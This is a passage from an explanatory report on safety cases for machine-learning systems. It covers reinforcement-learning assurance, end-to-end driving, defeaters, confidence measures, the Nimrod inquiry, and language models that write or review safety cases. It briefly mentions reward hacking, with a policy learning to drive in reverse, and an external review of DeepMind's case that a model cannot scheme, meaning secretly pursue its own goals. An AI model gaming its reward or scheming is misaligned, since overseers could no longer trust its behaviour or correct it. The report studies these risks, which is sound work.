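In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for the results. It gradually learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) presented an early GSN argument for systems that keep learning in service. The argument's goals are that the system is in a safe configuration, changes its configuration safely, and can otherwise reach a fail-safe state. They left the evidence for these goals to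 later work.

*Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) presents a more detailed case for the Quanser QCar, a scaled-down laboratory car. A learned policy decides how the car crosses a four-way intersection without traffic lights, among up to three other cars. The requirements describe behaviour, such as slowing down if the car detects another car in the collision area first, and avoiding collisions at least 96% of the time.

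Because the policy already existed, Sivakumar used only three of the six AMLAS stages: scoping, requirements and deployment. The case therefore has no separate arguments about training data, learning or verification. Its evidence is earlier results for four scenarios, in which all the cars crossed safely. These results have to support the claims that the requirements are valid, that the policy meets them, and that it still meets them in the car.

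Four successes are far too few to support the 96% requirement. Even if they were independent random encounters, the 95% upper bound on the collision probability would be about 53%. Supporting a 4% limit would take 74 encounters without a collision. The hazard analysis also set the goal of preventing unintended acceleration, but Sivakumar treats it as another goal about avoiding cars. A QCar that sped up for no reason at an empty intersection would still meet the specific requirements on slowing down and giving way.

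### The reward function and the simulator

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts all six AMLAS stages to reinforcement learning and calls the result AMLAS-RL. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a destination, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones. The policy controls the whole vehicle, so the system's safety requirements apply unchanged to the learned component.

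The data stage changes most. Three plans replace the three data sets. The developers write a training plan and an internal test plan, and a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers don't see. The four data qualities apply to the simulator and the training. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and supply inputs like those of the real sensors (relevance). The training plan must make the policy explore and, where necessary, revisit situations (balance).

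The hidden verification plan proved useful. It included trials that started close to the obstacle, and there the vehicle failed two of its three requirements:

| Measure | Limit | 500 random trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the destination before the energy runs out | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 20 timesteps | 15.51 | 23.48 |
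| Missions that end in a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The passes in the random trials are weaker evidence than they appear. With 500 trials, the success rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The requirement limits the vehicle's time in unsafe zones to 20 timesteps, but the tests compare that limit with the average across missions. If the vehicle spent 60 timesteps there in a quarter of missions and almost none in the rest, the average would be about 15, which would pass even though a quarter of the missions would be dangerous.

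The reward function takes over part of the role of labels, because it determines which behaviour the policy learns. In the example, the vehicle earns a reward for getting closer to the destination. The intended penalties are 0.1 for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. If $D_t$ is the remaining distance at time $t$ and $\beta$ a constant, the distance rewards for a mission of $T$ timesteps add up to

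$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) = \beta\,(D_0 - D_T)$$

This total depends only on where the vehicle starts and ends, not on how long it takes. The energy lasts for 250 timesteps, but training missions could run for 500, and neither the reward nor the policy's inputs include the energy level. The learning algorithm may give earlier rewards more weight, but the policy has no information about the deadline. In the random trials, about a third of missions neither reached the destination nor hit the obstacle, so the vehicle evidently ran out of energy in those missions.

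The reward function also omits the limit on time in unsafe zones. It subtracts 0.1 points for each timestep there, and the penalty does not increase at the twenty-first. A reviewer could find both gaps by comparing the reward function with the requirements line by line.

Such a review should also check signs and labels. The formula in Imrie and colleagues' paper subtracts negative penalties, so read literally it rewards collisions. Their formal properties also swap the labels for "collided" and "reached the destination", so as printed they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that these are misprints, but the same errors in code could produce a dangerous policy or a worthless proof.

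A correct formula can still lead to reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which might damage its load. Because a high reward is not evidence of safety, the verification team has to measure harm directly.

### Rebuilding the lower branches

Behavioural tests of the whole car support G2 most directly, because they test perception and driving together. However, they cover only the kinds of encounter that someone tests, and they rarely show why a failure happened. *Argus* cites studies in which end-to-end systems broke safety rules even in scenarios from their training. Repairs also require extensive retesting. Replacing the detector in SMIRK leaves the evidence about the radar and brakes intact, but retraining a driving model can change its behaviour in any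 situation, so the developers have to repeat all the tests.

Intermediate outputs give an end-to-end model something like a detector. Liao and colleagues note that recent end-to-end models increasingly produce detections, tracks and maps along the way. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026) describes a General Motors design in which parts of the network, called perception decoders, output objects in human-readable form. Developers can test these outputs against a limit on missed objects.

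The difficulty is that in this design the path also depends on the network's internal numbers, which can bypass the readable report. Let $m$ be the probability that the decoder misses a pedestrian for a whole encounter, and let $f_m$ and $f_d$ be the probabilities that the car fails to brake after a miss and after a detection. The total probability of failure is

$$P = m f_m + (1-m) f_d$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.1%, $f_m$ is 60% and $f_d$ is 0.5%. Then $P$ is about 0.56%, and the decoder has correctly reported the pedestrian in nearly nine out of ten failures. Limiting the decoder's misses would therefore not reduce most of the risk. Reviewers can inspect SMIRK's code between detection and braking, but here $f_d$ needs its own behavioural tests.

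A collision checker can reject a dangerous path without any explanation of why the model proposed it. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard whose rules limit throttle, braking or steering. On a benchmark of rare situations, the guard reduced critical collisions by up to 53% without retraining the model, so at least 47% remained. It works only with models that expose their own signals about the scene, so it may have nothing to check the path against if the model overlooks a pedestrian.

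Waymo's cars have a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Because this layer also uses AI, a safety case needs evidence that it is reliable, as well as an argument that it is independent of the model that proposes the paths. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the part of the company's model that generates paths also produces signals for validating them. If the layer relied on these signals alone, one perception error could lead the model to propose an unsafe path and the layer to approve it. A checker with its own radar could support a stronger claim about large obstacles, but it couldn't check whether the car had correctly interpreted a police officer's gesture.

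### The dispute over separable parts

Supporters of end-to-end driving argue that dividing the system into parts creates problems of its own. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company had used a modular design because it was easier to debug, but found human values hard to write as code, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Vijay Badrinarayanan of Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving, told Reuters reporter Shirouzu that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations nobody predicted. The section on test evidence gives some support to this view. The most common detection score explained only half of the variation in collisions, so meeting a limit set for the detector is not a close substitute for testing the car.

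Tesla has given regulators evidence about the whole system. Its *Article 39*, a collection of studies supporting European approval of its supervised driving system, reports 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, and more than 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities without a safety-critical event. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons don't control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and that drivers choose when to use the system.

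A human also supervises the system, so the figures describe the driver and the model together. Suppose drivers prevent nine out of ten collisions that the model would otherwise cause. Without them, a collision rate of 0.31 to 0.60 times that of manual driving would rise to about 3 to 6 times the manual rate. Tesla presents driver monitoring as part of the system's safety. Its evidence may therefore support a claim about supervised driving, but cannot support the same claim about a driverless car.

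Those who want separable parts emphasise what engineers can check before release. Agarwal argues that end-to-end systems are hard to validate because they lack component boundaries, and that adding guardrails doesn't solve this. Waymo calls its validation layer "non-negotiable". Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems don't meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Both companies are defending their own designs, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo favours also protect its lead. But the technology chief of Nissan, a Wayve customer, also told Shirouzu that it is difficult to see how Wayve's system makes decisions.

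When a system has no separate components, its safety argument can be divided by development stage instead. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), co-written by a Wayve employee, does this for Wayve's system, and then divides the argument further by factors such as people, tools and methods. It uses Assurance 2.0, a framework that extends CAE, instead of GSN. A full case would have at least 150 parts. The published extract includes test managers' résumés and reports confirming that they are qualified. Having qualified managers makes careless testing less likely, but it is not direct evidence that the car stops for a pedestrian.

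The two sides' designs are more alike than their arguments suggest. Waymo also trains its model end to end, and Wayve's system produces a map of safe paths. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher at Warwick and one of Chen's co-authors, told Shirouzu that he wouldn't call either technology safer. For a safety case, the number of networks matters less than whether assessors can test a claim about one part without relying on another. They can't do so with a readable output that the planner can ignore, or with a checker whose only input is the model's output. Evidence about the whole system avoids this problem, but developers need a great deal of it for rare collisions.

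## How much confidence the argument earns

An assessor reading a GSN diagram has to ask whether each claim is true, whether the evidence supports it, and how sure anyone can be of those two answers. These questions are easy to confuse because a goal with a test report under it looks the same in the diagram whether the report is excellent or nearly worthless.

SMIRK shows that whether a claim is true, how well the evidence supports it and how sure someone can be of it are different questions. Its developers claim that it misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In their tests it missed 3.2%, so the claim is true of the test images. The result is much weaker support for the claim that the car brakes whenever a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, because most of the misses were of one figure, a road worker. The images show only three figures, so even someone who knows these results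 can't be sure about pedestrians in general. A claim can also be true without any evidence for it, if an untested detector happens to work perfectly.

### Doubt about context, evidence and inference

Burton and Herd look for doubt in three places: the context of a claim, the evidence for it, and the inference from one to the other. They analyse a pedestrian-recognition network in this way. Applied to SMIRK's 7% goal, as if the car were to drive on real roads, the analysis might look like this:

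| | What the author asserts | Reason for doubt | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The specification covers the people the car will meet | Nobody can define "pedestrian" exactly, and SMIRK's requirements cover only upright people | Require the car to detect every obstacle, human or not, or narrow the operational design domain (ODD) |
| Evidence | The test images represent those people | The images come from a simulator and show three figures | Test with real and more varied people, and keep collecting data in service |
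| Inference | Few misses in the tests mean few misses on the road | Misses cluster on particular people | Investigate the causes of misses and set requirements that address them |

The remedies have drawbacks. For example, a car that must detect every obstacle no longer depends on a definition of "pedestrian", but it may brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

Burton and Herd also rank doubts by severity, using a scale from the economist Sheila Dow. At the lower levels, an analyst can express the doubt as a probability. At level 3, the evidence may be incomplete, and at level 4, the analyst may not know which features of the world matter. The definition of a pedestrian can involve level 4 doubt. More test images reduce sampling error but don't reduce doubt about features that nobody thought to vary.

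They conclude that a convincing argument may be possible if the task is simple and well specified, even if the network is hard to understand. The networks that compress the ACAS Xu table fit this description. A convincing argument may also be possible in an uncertain environment if engineers understand the system well. If the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they consider one inconceivable with the methods available in 2023. They advise restricting where the system operates and relaxing the restrictions as evidence accumulates.

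### Assurance deficits and confidence arguments

An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that limits confidence in a safety claim. A confidence argument is a separate argument that the remaining deficits are acceptable. Authors can attach it to the main argument at the assurance claim points described in the section on AMLAS, so that readers can follow the main argument without reading every qualification.

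SCSC gives the example of an insulin pump whose safety case relies on the design documents. One deficit is that the word processor might have corrupted a document. SCSC argues that there is no counter-evidence, because nobody has reported such faults in the word processor, and that the safety case is not sensitive to the deficit, because tests of the finished pump would reveal a wrong design anyway. However, the lack of reports means little if users rarely report faults.

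Neither claim would hold for SMIRK's few test figures. The road worker is counter-evidence. The safety case is also sensitive to the deficit, because nothing else in SMIRK brakes for a person it fails to recognise. Slightly inaccurate boxes around pedestrians would be easier to accept, because SMIRK gets the distance from the radar.

### Working through a defeater

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference between them. In Version 3 of GSN, a reviewer records a defeater as a goal or a solution and draws a dashed "challenges" arrow from it to the element or link in doubt. A cross on the target shows that the challenge has succeeded. If someone then successfully challenges the defeater, the original target is valid again. Experts judge how far a defeat spreads to the goals above.

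SCSC warns reviewers to aim a challenge at the right part of the argument. They can easily attack evidence that is perfectly valid when the real problem is what the author inferred from it. The road worker is a case in point:

- W1, goal: SMIRK brakes in time for any pedestrian in the car's path.
  - supported by W2, goal: SMIRK misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
    - supported by WSn1, solution: Verification results (3.2% missed)
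- WD1, goal: SMIRK can fail to brake for the road worker even though W2 is true.
  - challenges the link from W1 to W2
  - supported by WDSn1, solution: Results for each figure, and the rule that SMIRK never reconsiders a rejected object

The test results and W2 are both correct, so the cross belongs on the link between W2 and W1.

The developers might reply that they will let SMIRK reconsider rejected objects, which would give it more chances to recognise the person. A reviewer can challenge this reply because misses of the same person tend to cluster, and the cross would then remain in the GSN diagram.

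The developers then retrain the anomaly detector with many more human figures. They test the new version on ten figures new to both networks, including several road workers, and the car brakes in time in 30 encounters with each. This answers WD1, so they remove the cross. But the reviewer raises a narrower doubt, that ten figures are still very few. The calculation used earlier for SMIRK's three test figures still gives a 95% upper bound of about 26% on the share of people whose appearance the system cannot handle, and further encounters with the same ten figures would not reduce it.

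Under Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework, the people writing a safety case must defeat such a doubt, mitigate it or accept it as a residual doubt, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). If they can't eliminate or mitigate a significant doubt, the top claim fails. SMIRK's developers could mitigate theirs by making the car slow down gently for any unrecognised object on a collision course. Someone with the authority to approve the car would then have to accept or reject the remaining risk.

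Bloomfield and Rushby also restrict authors to five types of argument block, each with conditions that the author must justify. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) explains that the finished case includes the defeaters its authors have answered. This saves later reviewers from having to rediscover the same objections.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for such records. Its 16 criteria, drawn from 46 papers, cover who raised the defeater, what it affects, when and where it applies, why it matters and how the developers dealt with it. For example, the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind might fail if the drone meets unexpected wind shear higher up. The card would give the conditions in which this applies, the remaining risk and what should trigger a new review. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards in two case studies but have not yet tested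 them with users.

Researchers have little public material on defeaters in safety arguments. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters into seven categories, but reports only six safety arguments that included any, drawn from a search of two decades of papers and the researchers' own drone arguments.

### Putting a number on confidence

Reviewers can always think of another objection, so someone has to decide when confidence is high enough. Many researchers have tried to calculate that confidence. In some methods, the author estimates a probability for each of the lowest goals, and a Bayesian network combines them into a probability for the top claim. Methods based on Dempster–Shafer theory keep disbelief separate from ignorance, so they distinguish a goal that nobody has tested from one with mixed test results.

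A simple calculation shows the main difficulty. Suppose an argument works only if all $n$ of its lower claims are true, and an assessor is confident in each with probability $p$. The probability that all of them are true then lies in the range

$$\max(0,\ 1 - n(1-p)) \le P(\text{all true}) \le p$$

and equals $p^n$ if they are independent. With $p = 95\%$:

| Lower claims | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
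|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 86% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

With 20 claims, confidence in the top claim depends almost entirely on how the claims are related, which is rarely known. Many of SMIRK's claims depend on the same simulator and would probably fail together, so multiplying their probabilities would be wrong. The top claim could also be true even if a lower one is false.

The calculation also covers only the goals in the diagram. The emergency-brake structure in the first section had no goal for the radar, and no formula applied to that structure would have lowered the result to reflect the omission.

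Another approach is to count defeaters. If the authors have resolved nine out of ten, they write 9|10, which is called a Baconian probability. The count ignores how serious each defeater is, so the one left unresolved could still be enough to defeat the argument. Researchers also disagree about whether resolving a defeater should increase confidence at all. Some think it only restores the confidence the argument had before the objection, while others think that searching for defeaters justifies some additional confidence.

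*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports that Graydon and Holloway had little success reproducing published examples of numerical methods for assessing confidence, or found the results implausible. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Diemert and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The interviewees most often gained confidence through peer review, searching for defeaters and comparing the case with checklists. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones.

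*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby likewise argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. Their framework allows subjective probabilities as one input but leaves the thresholds to practitioners. Numerical estimates of confidence are easier to defend for a single goal with countable trials, such as encounters with a pedestrian, than for a whole argument.

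### The case against safety cases

Critics' most basic objection is that people who write safety cases set out to show that the system is safe. They usually work for the company that wants to sell or operate the system, and naturally look for evidence that supports each goal. Diemert and colleagues note that this kind of confirmation bias has contributed to severe accidents. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety case writers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. GSN had no standard notation for challenges to an argument until 2021, and using that notation is still optional.

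A safety case can also become a paper exercise. In September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recently completed safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave also criticised QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide independent advice.

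Long documents make this more likely. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers may spend so much effort finding the argument that they check its presentation instead of its reasoning. Complete documentation is no guarantee either, as SMIRK's problem with the road worker shows.

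There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Governments often introduced them together with new regulators and new safety measures, so it is hard to say which change helped. Major accidents are also too rare for a quick comparison. Suppose an industry has one every ten years on average, and safety cases halve the rate. Over a century, it would average five accidents instead of ten. But even if safety cases had no effect, there would be about a 7% chance of five or fewer, so a hundred years of records might not show whether they helped.

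Researchers could test smaller steps much sooner. They could plant flaws in a safety case and count how many the reviewers find. If planted and real flaws were equally hard to find, and reviewers found six of ten planted flaws and 12 real ones, the case would contain roughly 20 real flaws, eight of them undiscovered. Such experiments with human reviewers appear to be rare or nonexistent, even though regulators depend on human reviewers.

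### Independent review and fixed rules

Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and "home-grown", meaning written by the people responsible for the aircraft instead of outsourced. Defenders of safety cases can also point out that developers are biased even without them. With a written argument, outsiders at least have specific claims to challenge.

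*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how outside reviewers can test a safety case. Google DeepMind had published an argument that an AI model was not capable of scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Two reviewers each took a branch of the argument, looked for defeaters in every element, and then criticised each other's work. They found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing justifications for steps in the argument and unresolved defeaters. They could find these flaws because the argument was public and explicit, but nobody knows how many they missed.

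In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose making such checks a regular part of approval. Government bodies or accredited third parties would check that a case is complete and consistent, that its evidence is authentic, and that its safeguards still work over time. The Nimrod inquiry showed that appointing a reviewer doesn't ensure a thorough review. Reviewers need enough time and access to the raw results, and their income shouldn't depend on a favourable finding.

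Fixed rules can limit the damage when an argument is more persuasive than it should be. For example, a regulator could require every car to stop for a child-sized dummy that crosses the road at a set speed. A car that hits the dummy fails, however good its safety case looks. But developers can tune a car to pass fixed tests, and the tests cover only dangers the regulator foresaw. A safety case can address what the tests miss, so regulators have good reason to require both.

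### Language models as authors and critics

Writing and reviewing safety cases takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried to use language models for some of this work. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed 14 early works for NASA. Eight tested how well the models performed, some only by quizzing a model about notation. One group asked 13 knowledge questions and made six requests, such as for a goal with two sub-goals. Another group had a model look for defeaters to 58 propositions in a safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully identified more than half of the known defeaters.

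Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of these studies showed that the models were effective. The answers to the quiz questions are in online manuals. The human-written examples came from papers published before the models' training cut-offs, so the models might have been reproducing them. The examples were also much smaller than a real safety case.

A 2024 study had GPT-4 generate new defeaters, 75 for an adaptive cruise control system and 97 for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) reanalysed the results in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*. Two human reviewers gave each defeater 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three parts: what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. One defeater was that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the cruise control's radar and machine-learning system, so its failures might be unpredictable.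 It received full marks for the reason but none for the location, because it did not identify a particular claim.

The reviewers gave the reasons full marks in about two-thirds to three-quarters of cases, but often not for the same defeaters. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of ratings on which they agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. For the cruise-control reasons, they agreed on 42 of 75, or 56%, while chance would give 57%, so kappa was −0.02. Across the three parts and both systems, kappa never exceeded 0.44.

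Rohlinger and colleagues then trained small classifiers to rate the defeaters automatically. They report an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.84 on 92 defeaters that the human reviewers had rated differently. This score apparently counts an answer as correct if it matches either reviewer, so when one gives 1 point and the other gives 2, both answers are correct. The same classifier scored only 0.43 to 0.69 when compared with one reviewer at a time. Another classifier scored 0.88 on the cruise-control reasons, but its published precision and recall match those of a rule that gives every defeater full marks. The classifiers therefore provide little evidence about which defeaters are good.

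In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu and colleagues had four language models review whole arguments. Each model reviewed four GSN cases, two of them automotive, against four criteria, with three styles of prompt and five repetitions, giving 960 reviews in total. One human assessor rated all the reviews from 1 (best) to 5. Average ratings for informativeness ranged from 1.1 to 2.05 when the prompt gave step-by-step instructions, and from 2.65 to 3.65 when it was a plain request. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two best models, found that the safety case for a drug pump gave no evidence for its claim that the pump prevents overdoses.

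The models barely agreed on how good the cases were, with kappa values from −0.16 to 0.15. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still needed. Two of the cases contained known structural errors, such as duplicate labels. The three ratings measured how informative, coherent and useful each review was, not how many of these errors the models found, so a review could score well and still miss a serious flaw.

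More recent systems can write complete cases. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches a company's documents and assembles claims and evidence from them. The agent wrote 70 security cases for a wildfire monitor. Of the 356 items of evidence, 307 (86%) cited a source, though Ikhwantri and colleagues note that this measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. A second model, which checks whether one statement supports another, was 88% accurate, but the test sets had at most 30 examples. Only one expert, the product's owner, rated the plausibility of that model's explanations, giving them an average of 3.06 out of 5.

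All these experiments used models well behind today's best, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what current models can do. Better models still need better tests, and tests with planted flaws would work for models as well as people. Graydon and Lehman suggest also comparing models with people who have a good checklist, and they want experiments on how well people supervise a model's output, because checking an argument is a different task from writing one.

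Automation might also remove some of the benefit of writing a safety case. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, asks whether people produce good cases because of the struggle or despite it. An engineer who can't find evidence for a goal may discover that the car has a problem. If a model fills the gap with a plausible document, the engineer may never notice the problem.
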